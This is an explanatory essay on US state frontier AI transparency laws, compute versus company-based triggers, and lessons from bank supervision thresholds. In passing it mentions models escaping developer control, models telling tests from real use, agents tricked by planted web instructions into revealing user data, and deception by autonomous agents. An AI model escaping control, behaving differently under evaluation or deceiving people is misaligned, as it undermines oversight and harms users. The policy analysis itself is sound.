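# Transparency Requirements and Company-Based Regulation for Frontier AI Developers

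## What a minimal law for frontier AI developers is and where the idea came from

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law aimed at these companies. All three laws require a large developer to publish its plan for handling the most severe risks from its models and to report serious incidents to the state. They also prohibit it from making materially false statements about those risks or about how it follows the plan. None of the laws requires a permit to train or release a model, or lets a state official decide how safe a model has to be. In its analysis of the California bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the approach "very light-touch".

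### Basic concepts

The laws concern foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and which can power many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer makes such a model by running data through a network of connected processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the model makes mistakes. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, specialist labor and computing.

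Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process. It is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one operation, and the three state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOPs. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to reach that threshold. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it compute for longer when it answers. California's law counts the compute used for refining a model but not the compute used when it answers.

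A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, such as a promise to add specified security and deployment controls if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold, so the frameworks seem to have changed some decisions. Frameworks vary a good deal in where they set thresholds and in what the company promises to do when a model reaches one. A transparency report is a shorter document published with a particular model. It describes the model's uses and limits and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments.

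"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. Under California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of a few causes:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
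- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user

A minimal law therefore does not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or job losses. The European Union's rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

### The range of possible intervention

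Governments could do much less than this, or much more. From weakest to strongest, the main options are:

1. **Voluntary promises.** Companies say what they will do and nobody can compel them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. The federal government's June 2026 framework for testing models before release is also voluntary.
2. **Compulsory disclosure.** The company must publish its plans and report incidents, and the state can punish silence or falsehood. What goes into the plan remains largely the company's choice.
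3. **Outside verification.** An auditor, a government body or independent researchers check whether the published statements are true.
4. **Binding safety standards.** The state sets the level of safety that a developer must reach. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposed starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, under close supervision. It even suggested that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.
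5. **Licensing.** A developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) would have kept it for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches appeared inadequate, while judging that self-regulation alone would probably not suffice for frontier models.

The core of a minimal law is compulsory disclosure, along with incident reports and a ban on lying. Binding standards and licensing clearly go beyond it. The dispute is over whether it includes verification. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks published by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that California's legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition,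 while Illinois's legislators kept theirs.

There are reasonable arguments both for including audits in a minimal law and for leaving them out. An audit adds no safety standard of its own if the auditor only checks whether the company did what it said, and without some check the public has little reason to believe the disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement in California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But an auditor needs access to confidential systems and some agreed way of judging them, and the science of testing AI models is young. Once auditors start to judge whether a plan is *adequate*, they are in effect setting standards.

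The boundary between disclosure and binding standards is also unclear. California requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, which makes the framework legally binding. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The committee listed two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents of the California bill, though it noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

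### The case for starting low

The main argument for a minimal law starts from what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Waiting also does less to resolve the dilemma than one might hope, because the companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored major developers on their openness in 2024, with averages of 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigation and 15% for the effects of models once in use. A disclosure duty is attractive because it should be useful whether the risks prove large or small. The government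 will know more when it writes stricter rules if the risks are large, and if they are small, companies will have published some documents, many of which they already produce for internal use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists transparency and reporting by frontier developers among the ways policymakers could help research on AI risk.

The California Report, published in June 2025, turned this reasoning into a policy of "trust but verify". Government would trust developers' expertise in their own technology and arrange for others to test their claims. Bommasani and colleagues wanted public disclosure of safety practices and pre-release testing, legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. They based their case for acting early partly on the history of the internet,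 whose designers built it for a small community of trusted users. Researchers had pointed out its security weaknesses well before 1988, when a graduate student's runaway program infected 5–10% of connected machines within a day, and fixing the design afterwards proved very hard.

Bommasani and colleagues based their case for verification on the tobacco and oil industries, where companies' internal research confirmed dangers that they disputed in public. They added that AI companies do not necessarily share those motives. They still concluded that transparency is necessary but insufficient, so their report does not support a law that only requires disclosure, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

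Bommasani and colleagues also responded to critics who think a reporting duty goes too far because it might expose trade secrets, slow innovation, or violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. They replied that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to state plain, uncontroversial facts, and that the industry is so opaque that it could disclose much more with few drawbacks. The second claim is plausible, but they offered it as a strong belief and did not measure the drawbacks. Other critics fear "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents instead of making anything safer. Bommasani and colleagues answered that governments should plan in advance how they will use the information. That seems right, though it implies that disclosure accomplishes little by itself.

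Two further considerations limit the argument. A developer can disclose only what it knows, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so an honest report may understate the danger. And the case for starting low weakens as evidence comes in. By November 2026 Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, could write that risks once hypothetical had become documented: models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They still defended California's law as a critical first step, but said it should not be the last. (Scott Singer was a lead writer of the California Report too, so this is not an outsider's verdict.)

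### From SB 1047 to three state laws

The minimal approach grew out of the failure of a more demanding one. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers, and the firms that rent them computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, the parts that drew the most criticism were new liability for harms, a built-in ability to shut models down, and a duty on cloud companies to identify their customers. The bill would also have required outside audits, according to Lawfare.

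Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Yet he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

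Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the working group that wrote the California Report. Its final version came out on June 17, 2025, and Wiener's next bill set out to put its recommendations into law. Three statutes followed:

- **SB 53 (California)**, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
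- **The RAISE Act (New York)**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended on March 27, 2026, imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027 and gives the state's Department of Financial Services power to make rules.
- **SB 315 (Illinois)**, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, follows the same model and adds a yearly independent audit of large developers.

The California and New York laws both became less demanding before taking effect. California's legislators dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad obligations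 "without adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it close to California's law. Illinois moved toward stricter requirements. Its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

SB 53 addressed Newsom's complaint about stringency but mostly did not address his complaint about coverage. It still depends on training compute, and its revenue threshold exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, so it does not cover the kind of small, specialized model Newsom worried about. CSIS concludes more broadly that the heaviest state proposals have failed while modest ones close to industry practice have become law. That pattern is good evidence about which proposals can pass, but weak evidence about which would work.

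Even so, lawmakers estimate that the three states that now have the modest version make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

### Disclosure and company-based coverage

These laws combine two independent ideas. The first is to require disclosure. The second is to decide who is covered based on characteristics of the company, such as its revenue or research spending, and to regulate the company's conduct as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a detailed case for this company-based approach in 2025.

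A legislature can require disclosure without company-based regulation. California's AB 2013, a 2024 law that Bommasani and colleagues discuss, requires public information about the data behind generative AI systems, and the EU's AI Act requires a public summary of training data for every general-purpose model on the European market. These duties apply to the system or model, regardless of the firm's size. A legislature could also require every company that spends more than a set amount on AI research to have a license or insurance, without requiring it to publish anything.

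SB 53 combines model-based and company-based regulation. A company qualifies as a frontier developer based on the compute used to train a model, and as a large frontier developer based also on its revenue. The law requires a transparency report for each new model and a safety framework that must also cover the company's internal governance and its own use of unreleased models.

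## Choosing what the law attaches to: the company, the model or the use

Every regulatory statute needs a trigger, the condition that decides who has to comply. For a law on frontier AI, the trigger can be a property of the model, such as the compute used to train it, a use, such as hiring or lending, or a property of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for a company-based trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025. They confined their argument to the new and severe risks of the most advanced systems and presented it as exploratory. Their scheme would keep rules about models and uses, but in a smaller role.

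Dean Ball wrote the paper before working on AI policy at the White House, and has since joined OpenAI, which the proposal would regulate. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he would lead a new team, Strategic Futures. The team's work includes proposals for legislation, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball* profile. The proposal is hard to read as a favor to OpenAI, because the paper predates the job and a high spending trigger would cover OpenAI but not its smaller rivals.

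### Training compute as a weakening proxy

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy, though they accept proxies in general because laws often rely on them.

Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024, about two weeks before the veto. (They place the release just after it, but the order doesn't affect the argument.) OpenAI used reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) to train o1 to reason through a question before answering. It beat other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and did even better with more time to compute. OpenAI released a much smaller version, o1-mini, at the same time. It also beat many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 would almost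 certainly not have covered it.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, review it in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. In one case, a new technique for using more compute on each answer let a model with 4 billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that no existing compute threshold counts the compute a model uses when it answers. It also lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use unusually large amounts of compute on answers.

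Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute should be used to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, not to measure how dangerous they are. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute the most suitable metric for this purpose because it correlates with capability and regulators can quantify it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes a threshold as a filter that prompts a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after the veto, describes a system in which developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, and the government would impose restrictions only on the basis of the results. It argues that without a threshold, every new model would need tests that many startups could not afford.

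This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a filter has to catch the models that need testing. It can let in harmless models, since the tests will clear them, but a capable model below the threshold never gets tested, as would have happened with o1-mini. Transformer suggested counting reinforcement learning or even inference compute (the compute used for answering), or adding a clause to cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though it admitted that such a clause was "a bit of a fudge". SB 1047 contained one in May 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, legislators later replaced this safeguard against missing capable models with a minimum training cost, which excluded cheap ones.

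Part of the criticism also does not apply to the laws that legislatures later passed. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that they use "training compute" to mean the compute used before reinforcement learning begins. California's statute counts later refinement too, so a developer that shifts its effort to reinforcement learning is still covered. The criticism does hold for inference, because the statute does not count it.

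Compute thresholds can also cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold starts to cover ordinary models and the smaller firms that make them, and regulators with little technical staff have to divide their attention among more developers. The United States had this problem with export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Officials had to keep raising the speed that defined a supercomputer, until the measure itself became useless and the controls were ineffective for several years. As one remedy, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests a moving threshold that covers models within a factor of ten of the highest-compute model at any given time.

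### What to count

A legislature that settles on training compute still has to decide what belongs in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the difficulties:

- Developers use models to generate synthetic data for training other models. Does the compute spent on generating it count?
- Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. Does the repeated work count twice, and does a failed experiment count at all?
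- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, is all of that use training?
- If a model above the threshold designs a more efficient successor that falls below it, does the law cover the successor?

Some of these questions have workable answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points to the recital of the EU's AI Act that counts the compute used for both synthetic data and fine-tuning. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting everything a project spends, including on discarded work, because exclusions would let developers leave out large parts of what they do. Continual learning looks harder, because if all use counts as training, a modest model with many customers will eventually exceed any compute threshold.

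Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer all of these questions, but worry that states will answer them differently, so that a model covered by the law in one state is exempt in another. They also worry that developers will arrange their accounts to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on defining frontier AI in 2023, had already pointed to similar avoidance in banking. When US rules required banks to report transactions above $10,000, many people split large transactions into smaller ones.

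A spending trigger has accounting problems of its own. The sample text in the Carnegie paper covers anyone who spent, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on developing broadly capable AI. Someone would have to decide how to divide the cost of chips that both train models and serve customers, and which engineers' salaries count as AI research. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes policymakers for defining the frontier by inputs such as compute and chip performance instead of observed effects. That criticism would also apply to a spending trigger, since spending is an input.

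The company trigger does have a practical advantage. If the leading developers spend many times the threshold, disputes about whether particular expenses count will not change which companies are covered, and there are few companies to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten at the American frontier. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would not have to update the law often. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) predicted that many more companies would produce frontier models if ever-larger training runs stopped being the main route to progress. In June 2026 Goemans and colleagues still described development as concentrated in a small number of companies, so the prediction has not yet come true.

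### Covering whatever proves dangerous

A legislature could avoid proxies and cover any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a robust tendency to deceive people. But researchers disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them. The properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to observe, so a law meant to gather early evidence would apply only after someone had found that evidence.

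A worse problem is that if a company comes under the law only when it discovers something dangerous, it has a reason not to look. This could do real damage because the companies hold much of the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cautiously consider such a trigger for developers whose systems *clearly* show highly dangerous capabilities.

Whatever triggers the law, a duty to report bad findings can discourage a company from looking for them. But a company the law already covers cannot escape it by staying ignorant, and the law can require the company to disclose which tests it ran.

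### Risks outside any single model

Some of the risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan do not come from a model's properties, and could arise even if all of a company's models passed every test. A foreign government might steal a secret training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. A badly vetted employee might sabotage the systems a company uses to keep its work safe. A company might quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent both.

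Other risks come from combining models with each other or with tools. Suppose a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent, which it has made sure lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a much weaker model that has some of that knowledge. The two may be dangerous together even if each is fairly safe alone. Similarly, a hundred small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even though none took much compute to train. Goemans and colleagues give a real example of a system that did more than its underlying model could do alone. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw.

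Even a single model does not stay safe permanently, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Someone can also plant instructions on a web page that trick an AI agent into revealing its user's data. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that safety depends largely on how a company runs and monitors its systems. They compare AI to banking, where a process failure can make a sound product risky overnight, and contrast it with drugs, which rarely become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

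Accidents in older industries suggest that regulators should look at the organization as well as the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's finding that the Chernobyl disaster resulted from both flaws in the reactor's design and a long series of human errors and violations of operating rules. But the paper also says there were no known precedents for outsiders assessing an AI company's risk culture or internal processes. A law can already impose company-wide duties, but for now it will be hard to tell whether companies are meeting some of them.

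### Use-based regulation and the Texas job advertisement

Use-based regulation applies to what people do with AI, however a company built it. For frontier risks, it comes too late and falls on the wrong people. If a model has learned in training to deceive, the businesses that use it will usually be unable to tell, and they may be its victims. Relying on a bill from Texas, Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because they cover so many more people.

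In late 2024 the Texas legislator Giovanni Capriglione introduced HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. It dealt with "consequential decisions", meaning those with a material effect on a consumer's access to things like employment, housing, insurance or financial services. An AI system would have counted as high-risk if it was a "substantial factor" in such a decision. A business using a high-risk system would have needed a risk management policy and a yearly assessment of whether the system might discriminate.

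Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. People who never see it are unlikely to apply, so the algorithm has affected their access to employment. The business has therefore arguably used a high-risk system and has to do the paperwork. They think the same might be true of an employer who used a language model to help write the job description.

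The text of the bill only partly supports this. It exempted small businesses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, so the employer in their example would have had no duties. A "substantial factor" had to weigh more heavily than any other factor in the decision, which makes the job description a weak example. The bill also excluded people acting in an employment context from its definition of "consumer", which is hard to reconcile with counting employment decisions as consequential. An employer may not "deploy" an algorithm that the platform runs. One assessment could also cover a set of comparable systems for a year, so nobody would have had to write one for every post.

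The example is still partly valid. A court could treat the choice of who sees a large employer's advertisement as a decision in its own right, and the algorithm would outweigh every other factor in that decision. The employer would at least want legal advice before posting, and the cost of such advice would be significant across a whole economy.

Capriglione replaced the original Texas bill after companies complained that its requirements were vague and overly broad, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*. The new bill, HB 149, dropped the high-risk category and the impact assessments for private companies, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22, 2025, according to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), about two weeks before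 the Carnegie paper came out.

HB 149 was still partly use-based. For example, as filed, it prohibited people from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. So the burden came mainly from HB 1709's broad categories and compulsory assessments, neither of which a use-based law needs. Timing is a stronger objection to use-based law. Rules for employers or banks apply once a model is in use, so they will not reveal that a developer has lost control of a model it has never released.

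### Separating the trigger from the duties

Legislators can choose a law's duties separately from its trigger. They could use spending to identify the companies and then require a report on each model. They could also use a model to identify the companies and then regulate all of those companies' risky activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the second approach, a hybrid in which a developer's security, governance and other models would come under the law once the developer has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the weaknesses of a compute trigger.

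Stolen secrets, sabotage and dangerous combinations of models are good reasons for company-wide duties but much weaker reasons for a company *trigger*. A hybrid law, which imposes company-wide duties once a developer trains a large enough model, can cover those risks too. It can even cover a model like o1-mini, as long as the developer has trained something larger. The remaining argument for a company trigger is that spending may be a simpler and steadier test than compute. That is plausible, but it is a more modest claim than the paper as a whole might suggest.

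The table applies each trigger to four cases.

| Case | Model's training compute | Company's AI spending | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer releases a small but very capable model | Missed, unless a larger model brings in the whole company | Covered | Covered only for listed uses |
| Thieves take a leading developer's training methods | Covered only if the duties extend to company security | Covered only if the duties extend to company security | Missed |
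| A bank refuses a loan on an AI system's advice | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| A small developer releases a dangerous model | Covered only above the threshold | Missed | Covered only for listed uses |

California's SB 53 is a hybrid of this kind, but it goes only part of the way toward company-wide regulation. It requires transparency reports for models above the compute threshold, so a small model with strong reasoning abilities may not need one even if its developer is subject to the law.

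Goemans and colleagues, who favor company-based rules as one layer among several, also warn that licensing or other entry requirements could protect established companies from competition, and that companies could turn governance duties into box-ticking. A disclosure law with a high spending threshold largely avoids the first problem because it exempts newcomers. But the threshold does not prevent box-ticking, which is much like the "transparency washing" that critics of disclosure laws fear.

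### What counts as a new model?

If a law requires a report on each new model, someone has to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to tools. A strict definition would require a report after every small adjustment, while a looser one could exempt an important change. California's statute applies to a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, which leaves developers to judge what is substantial. Caputo finds a related difficulty in the EU's AI Act, which refers to "models" even though systems and agents built from them may become the more important source of risk.

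Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the question irrelevant by requiring a company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. The company would also report how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capabilities substantially or add a substantial risk of severe harm.

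Suppose a company lets an existing model work on each problem for ten times as long. Under a law about new models, the company would have to determine whether this is still the same model. The Carnegie proposal would instead require it to disclose the change right away if the change is likely to make the system much more capable or dangerous. Otherwise, any important discoveries would go into the next regular report. The proposal takes the same approach to model specs, the documents that describe how a model is supposed to behave. Every publicly available system would need an up-to-date spec, but the company could decide whether to write one document or several.

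Regular reports remove the definitional problem, but the duty that applies between reports brings some of it back. People can dispute what counts as a "substantial" gain in capability as easily as what counts as a "substantial" modification, though the dispute would at least be about risk. Legislators can also require regular reports without a company trigger. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

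### Splitting the company to avoid the law

A developer near a spending threshold might divide its research among several legal entities so that none crosses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this trick before. Courts sometimes "pierce the veil", disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets of related companies, labor law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking regulators ask whether firms are under common control. They add that a sham would be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier.

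I would not put equal weight on all of these tools.

In the veil-piercing case *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), an owner had divided a New York taxi fleet among ten corporations, and the state's highest court declined to hold the owner personally liable on the facts alleged. Writing a common-control test into the statute is safer than relying on veil-piercing, because the state does not have to prove abuse of the corporate form. California's revenue test works this way, adding together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

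Common-control tests do not help when the companies really are independent. A startup that builds on a model another company paid to train may spend little and still end up with a very capable system, without having evaded anything.

### When dangerous capabilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about evasion than about dangerous capabilities in models well behind the frontier. If such models could help many people make biological weapons, a law that covers only the biggest spenders would miss much of the danger. They argue that the law would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose distinctive risks, such as sophisticated deception by autonomous agents.

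They concede that they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else. A separate company-based law might work if only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous capability, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable. Strict limits on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might fail anyway without close international coordination. They most firmly endorse investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier AI.

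Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made this objection much less hypothetical. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from China, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small units of text that models process. Someone with bad intentions may therefore be able to use a downloaded model and enough computing power instead of defeating a leading company's safeguards. Goemans and colleagues conclude that company-based rules are poorly suited to open-weight models and to development spread across many parties.

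Benchmark scores do not show that anyone can build a weapon, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known gains from adding tools came from systems built on models at or near the frontier. They respond that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the leading companies stay ahead. That seems right, and it means the company-based approach covers a shrinking share of the people who could cause harm with AI.

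A compute trigger would not necessarily do better, because a high compute threshold also exempts cheap models. Under either trigger, the state can require a developer to test a model and publish the results before releasing the weights. After release, neither the developer nor the state can recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. If the developer is abroad, an American state may struggle to enforce even the testing and publication requirements.

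The choice depends largely on the law's purpose. Toner and Fist thought frontier regulation could more feasibly target the most advanced models at a given time than all models above a fixed level of risk. Spending is a reasonable guide to where new dangers will appear first, but not to who can exploit them a year or two later. For that later stage, Goemans and colleagues look to measures that work regardless of which model someone uses, such as the US AI Action Plan's requirement that federally funded researchers order synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers with robust screening.

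## How banking, insurance and platform law regulate by company

One argument for a company-based AI law is that governments already regulate other industries this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that US law has regulated corporate entities for centuries, "often with considerable success". They point mainly to finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly, but they do not examine how well regulation has worked there. The results are more mixed than the quotation suggests, and they come from laws that require much more of companies than disclosure.

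American states regulate insurance partly by company and partly by product. They license each insurer, require it to hold capital in proportion to its risks, and can take it over if its capital runs low. Many states also review individual policies and prices. Banking is a better example of regulation by company because Congress and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises large banks, have tied many duties to a company's size.

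### Bank supervision by size

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards included extra capital and liquidity, a plan for winding down the company if it failed, and stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but allowed the Fed to apply the standards to companies with at least $100 billion, according to a Fed notice in the Federal Register (2026).

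The Fed used that discretion in 2019 to create four categories, described in American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Category I has the strictest rules.

| Category | Banks covered |
|---|---|
| I | The eight American banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system |
| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or over $100 billion with more than $75 billion in cross-border activity |
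| III | Over $250 billion in assets, or more than $75 billion in non-bank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets |

A bank's size therefore mostly determines its category, but a fairly small bank can move up if its business is risky in one of the listed ways.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology startups and held their deposits. Its parent company's assets roughly tripled, from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, a day after the bank announced a large loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

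The company would have faced the stricter standards years earlier under the original $50 billion threshold. The 2019 rules put it in Category IV, and because the Fed phased in the duties, its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024.

People still disagree about how much this mattered. A review led by Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, mainly blamed the bank's managers but also found that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision had contributed. It estimated that, under the earlier liquidity rule, the company would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Defenders of the 2018 law reply that supervisors already had the powers they needed, and that an earlier stress test would probably have missed the problem because the Fed's tests at the time used scenarios with falling interest rates.

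Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed, so they knew about many of its weaknesses but were slow to act. But it is harder to delay acting on a measured shortfall in liquid assets than on a critical letter. The lighter rules probably made the failure more likely, though nobody can show that the old rules would have prevented it.

The government had put the bank in its least demanding category for large banks. Within days of the run, it declared the failure a threat to the whole financial system and guaranteed every deposit. The bank's size in a given year had been a poor guide to the damage it could do, partly because it had grown so fast. An AI law could easily have the same problem. California's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer could become important well before it counts as large.

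### Where the bank thresholds stand now

The Fed plans to raise the thresholds again. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told Congress in June that small, low-risk banks cross fixed thresholds simply by growing with the economy. Bowman (2026) gave the example of rules on lending to bank insiders, whose thresholds are decades old. In January, according to Banking Dive, she had proposed adjusting the thresholds in line with nominal GDP, which reflects both growth and inflation.

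In September Reuters reported that the Fed was considering a top threshold of about $1 trillion and a lower one of about $150 billion for some requirements, according to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 证券时报. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that banks would need to be bigger before tougher standards applied. But according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, the Fed's Bowman testified on December 1 that the Fed was still developing its proposal, which would adjust thresholds every five years. For now, the thresholds are still $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion.

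The Fed cannot change all of these thresholds alone, because only Congress can change the requirement to stress-test banks at the $100 billion level or the stricter standards for banks above $250 billion. U.S. Congress' *Tailoring and Indexing Enhanced Regulations Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would index thresholds written into statute, passed a House committee in February 2026.

Banks say the thresholds also encourage them to stay just below, because crossing $100 billion in assets can cost tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting. According to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks and savings institutions in ten years. That number is consistent with the banks' claim, although mergers also depend on interest rates and competition policy. A developer would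 have much less reason to stay small to avoid publishing a safety framework, because publishing one costs far less than meeting bank capital rules.

### Designating firms one at a time

The Dodd-Frank Act dealt differently with large financial companies that are not banks. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The Council can put one of these companies under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or mix of activities could threaten US financial stability.

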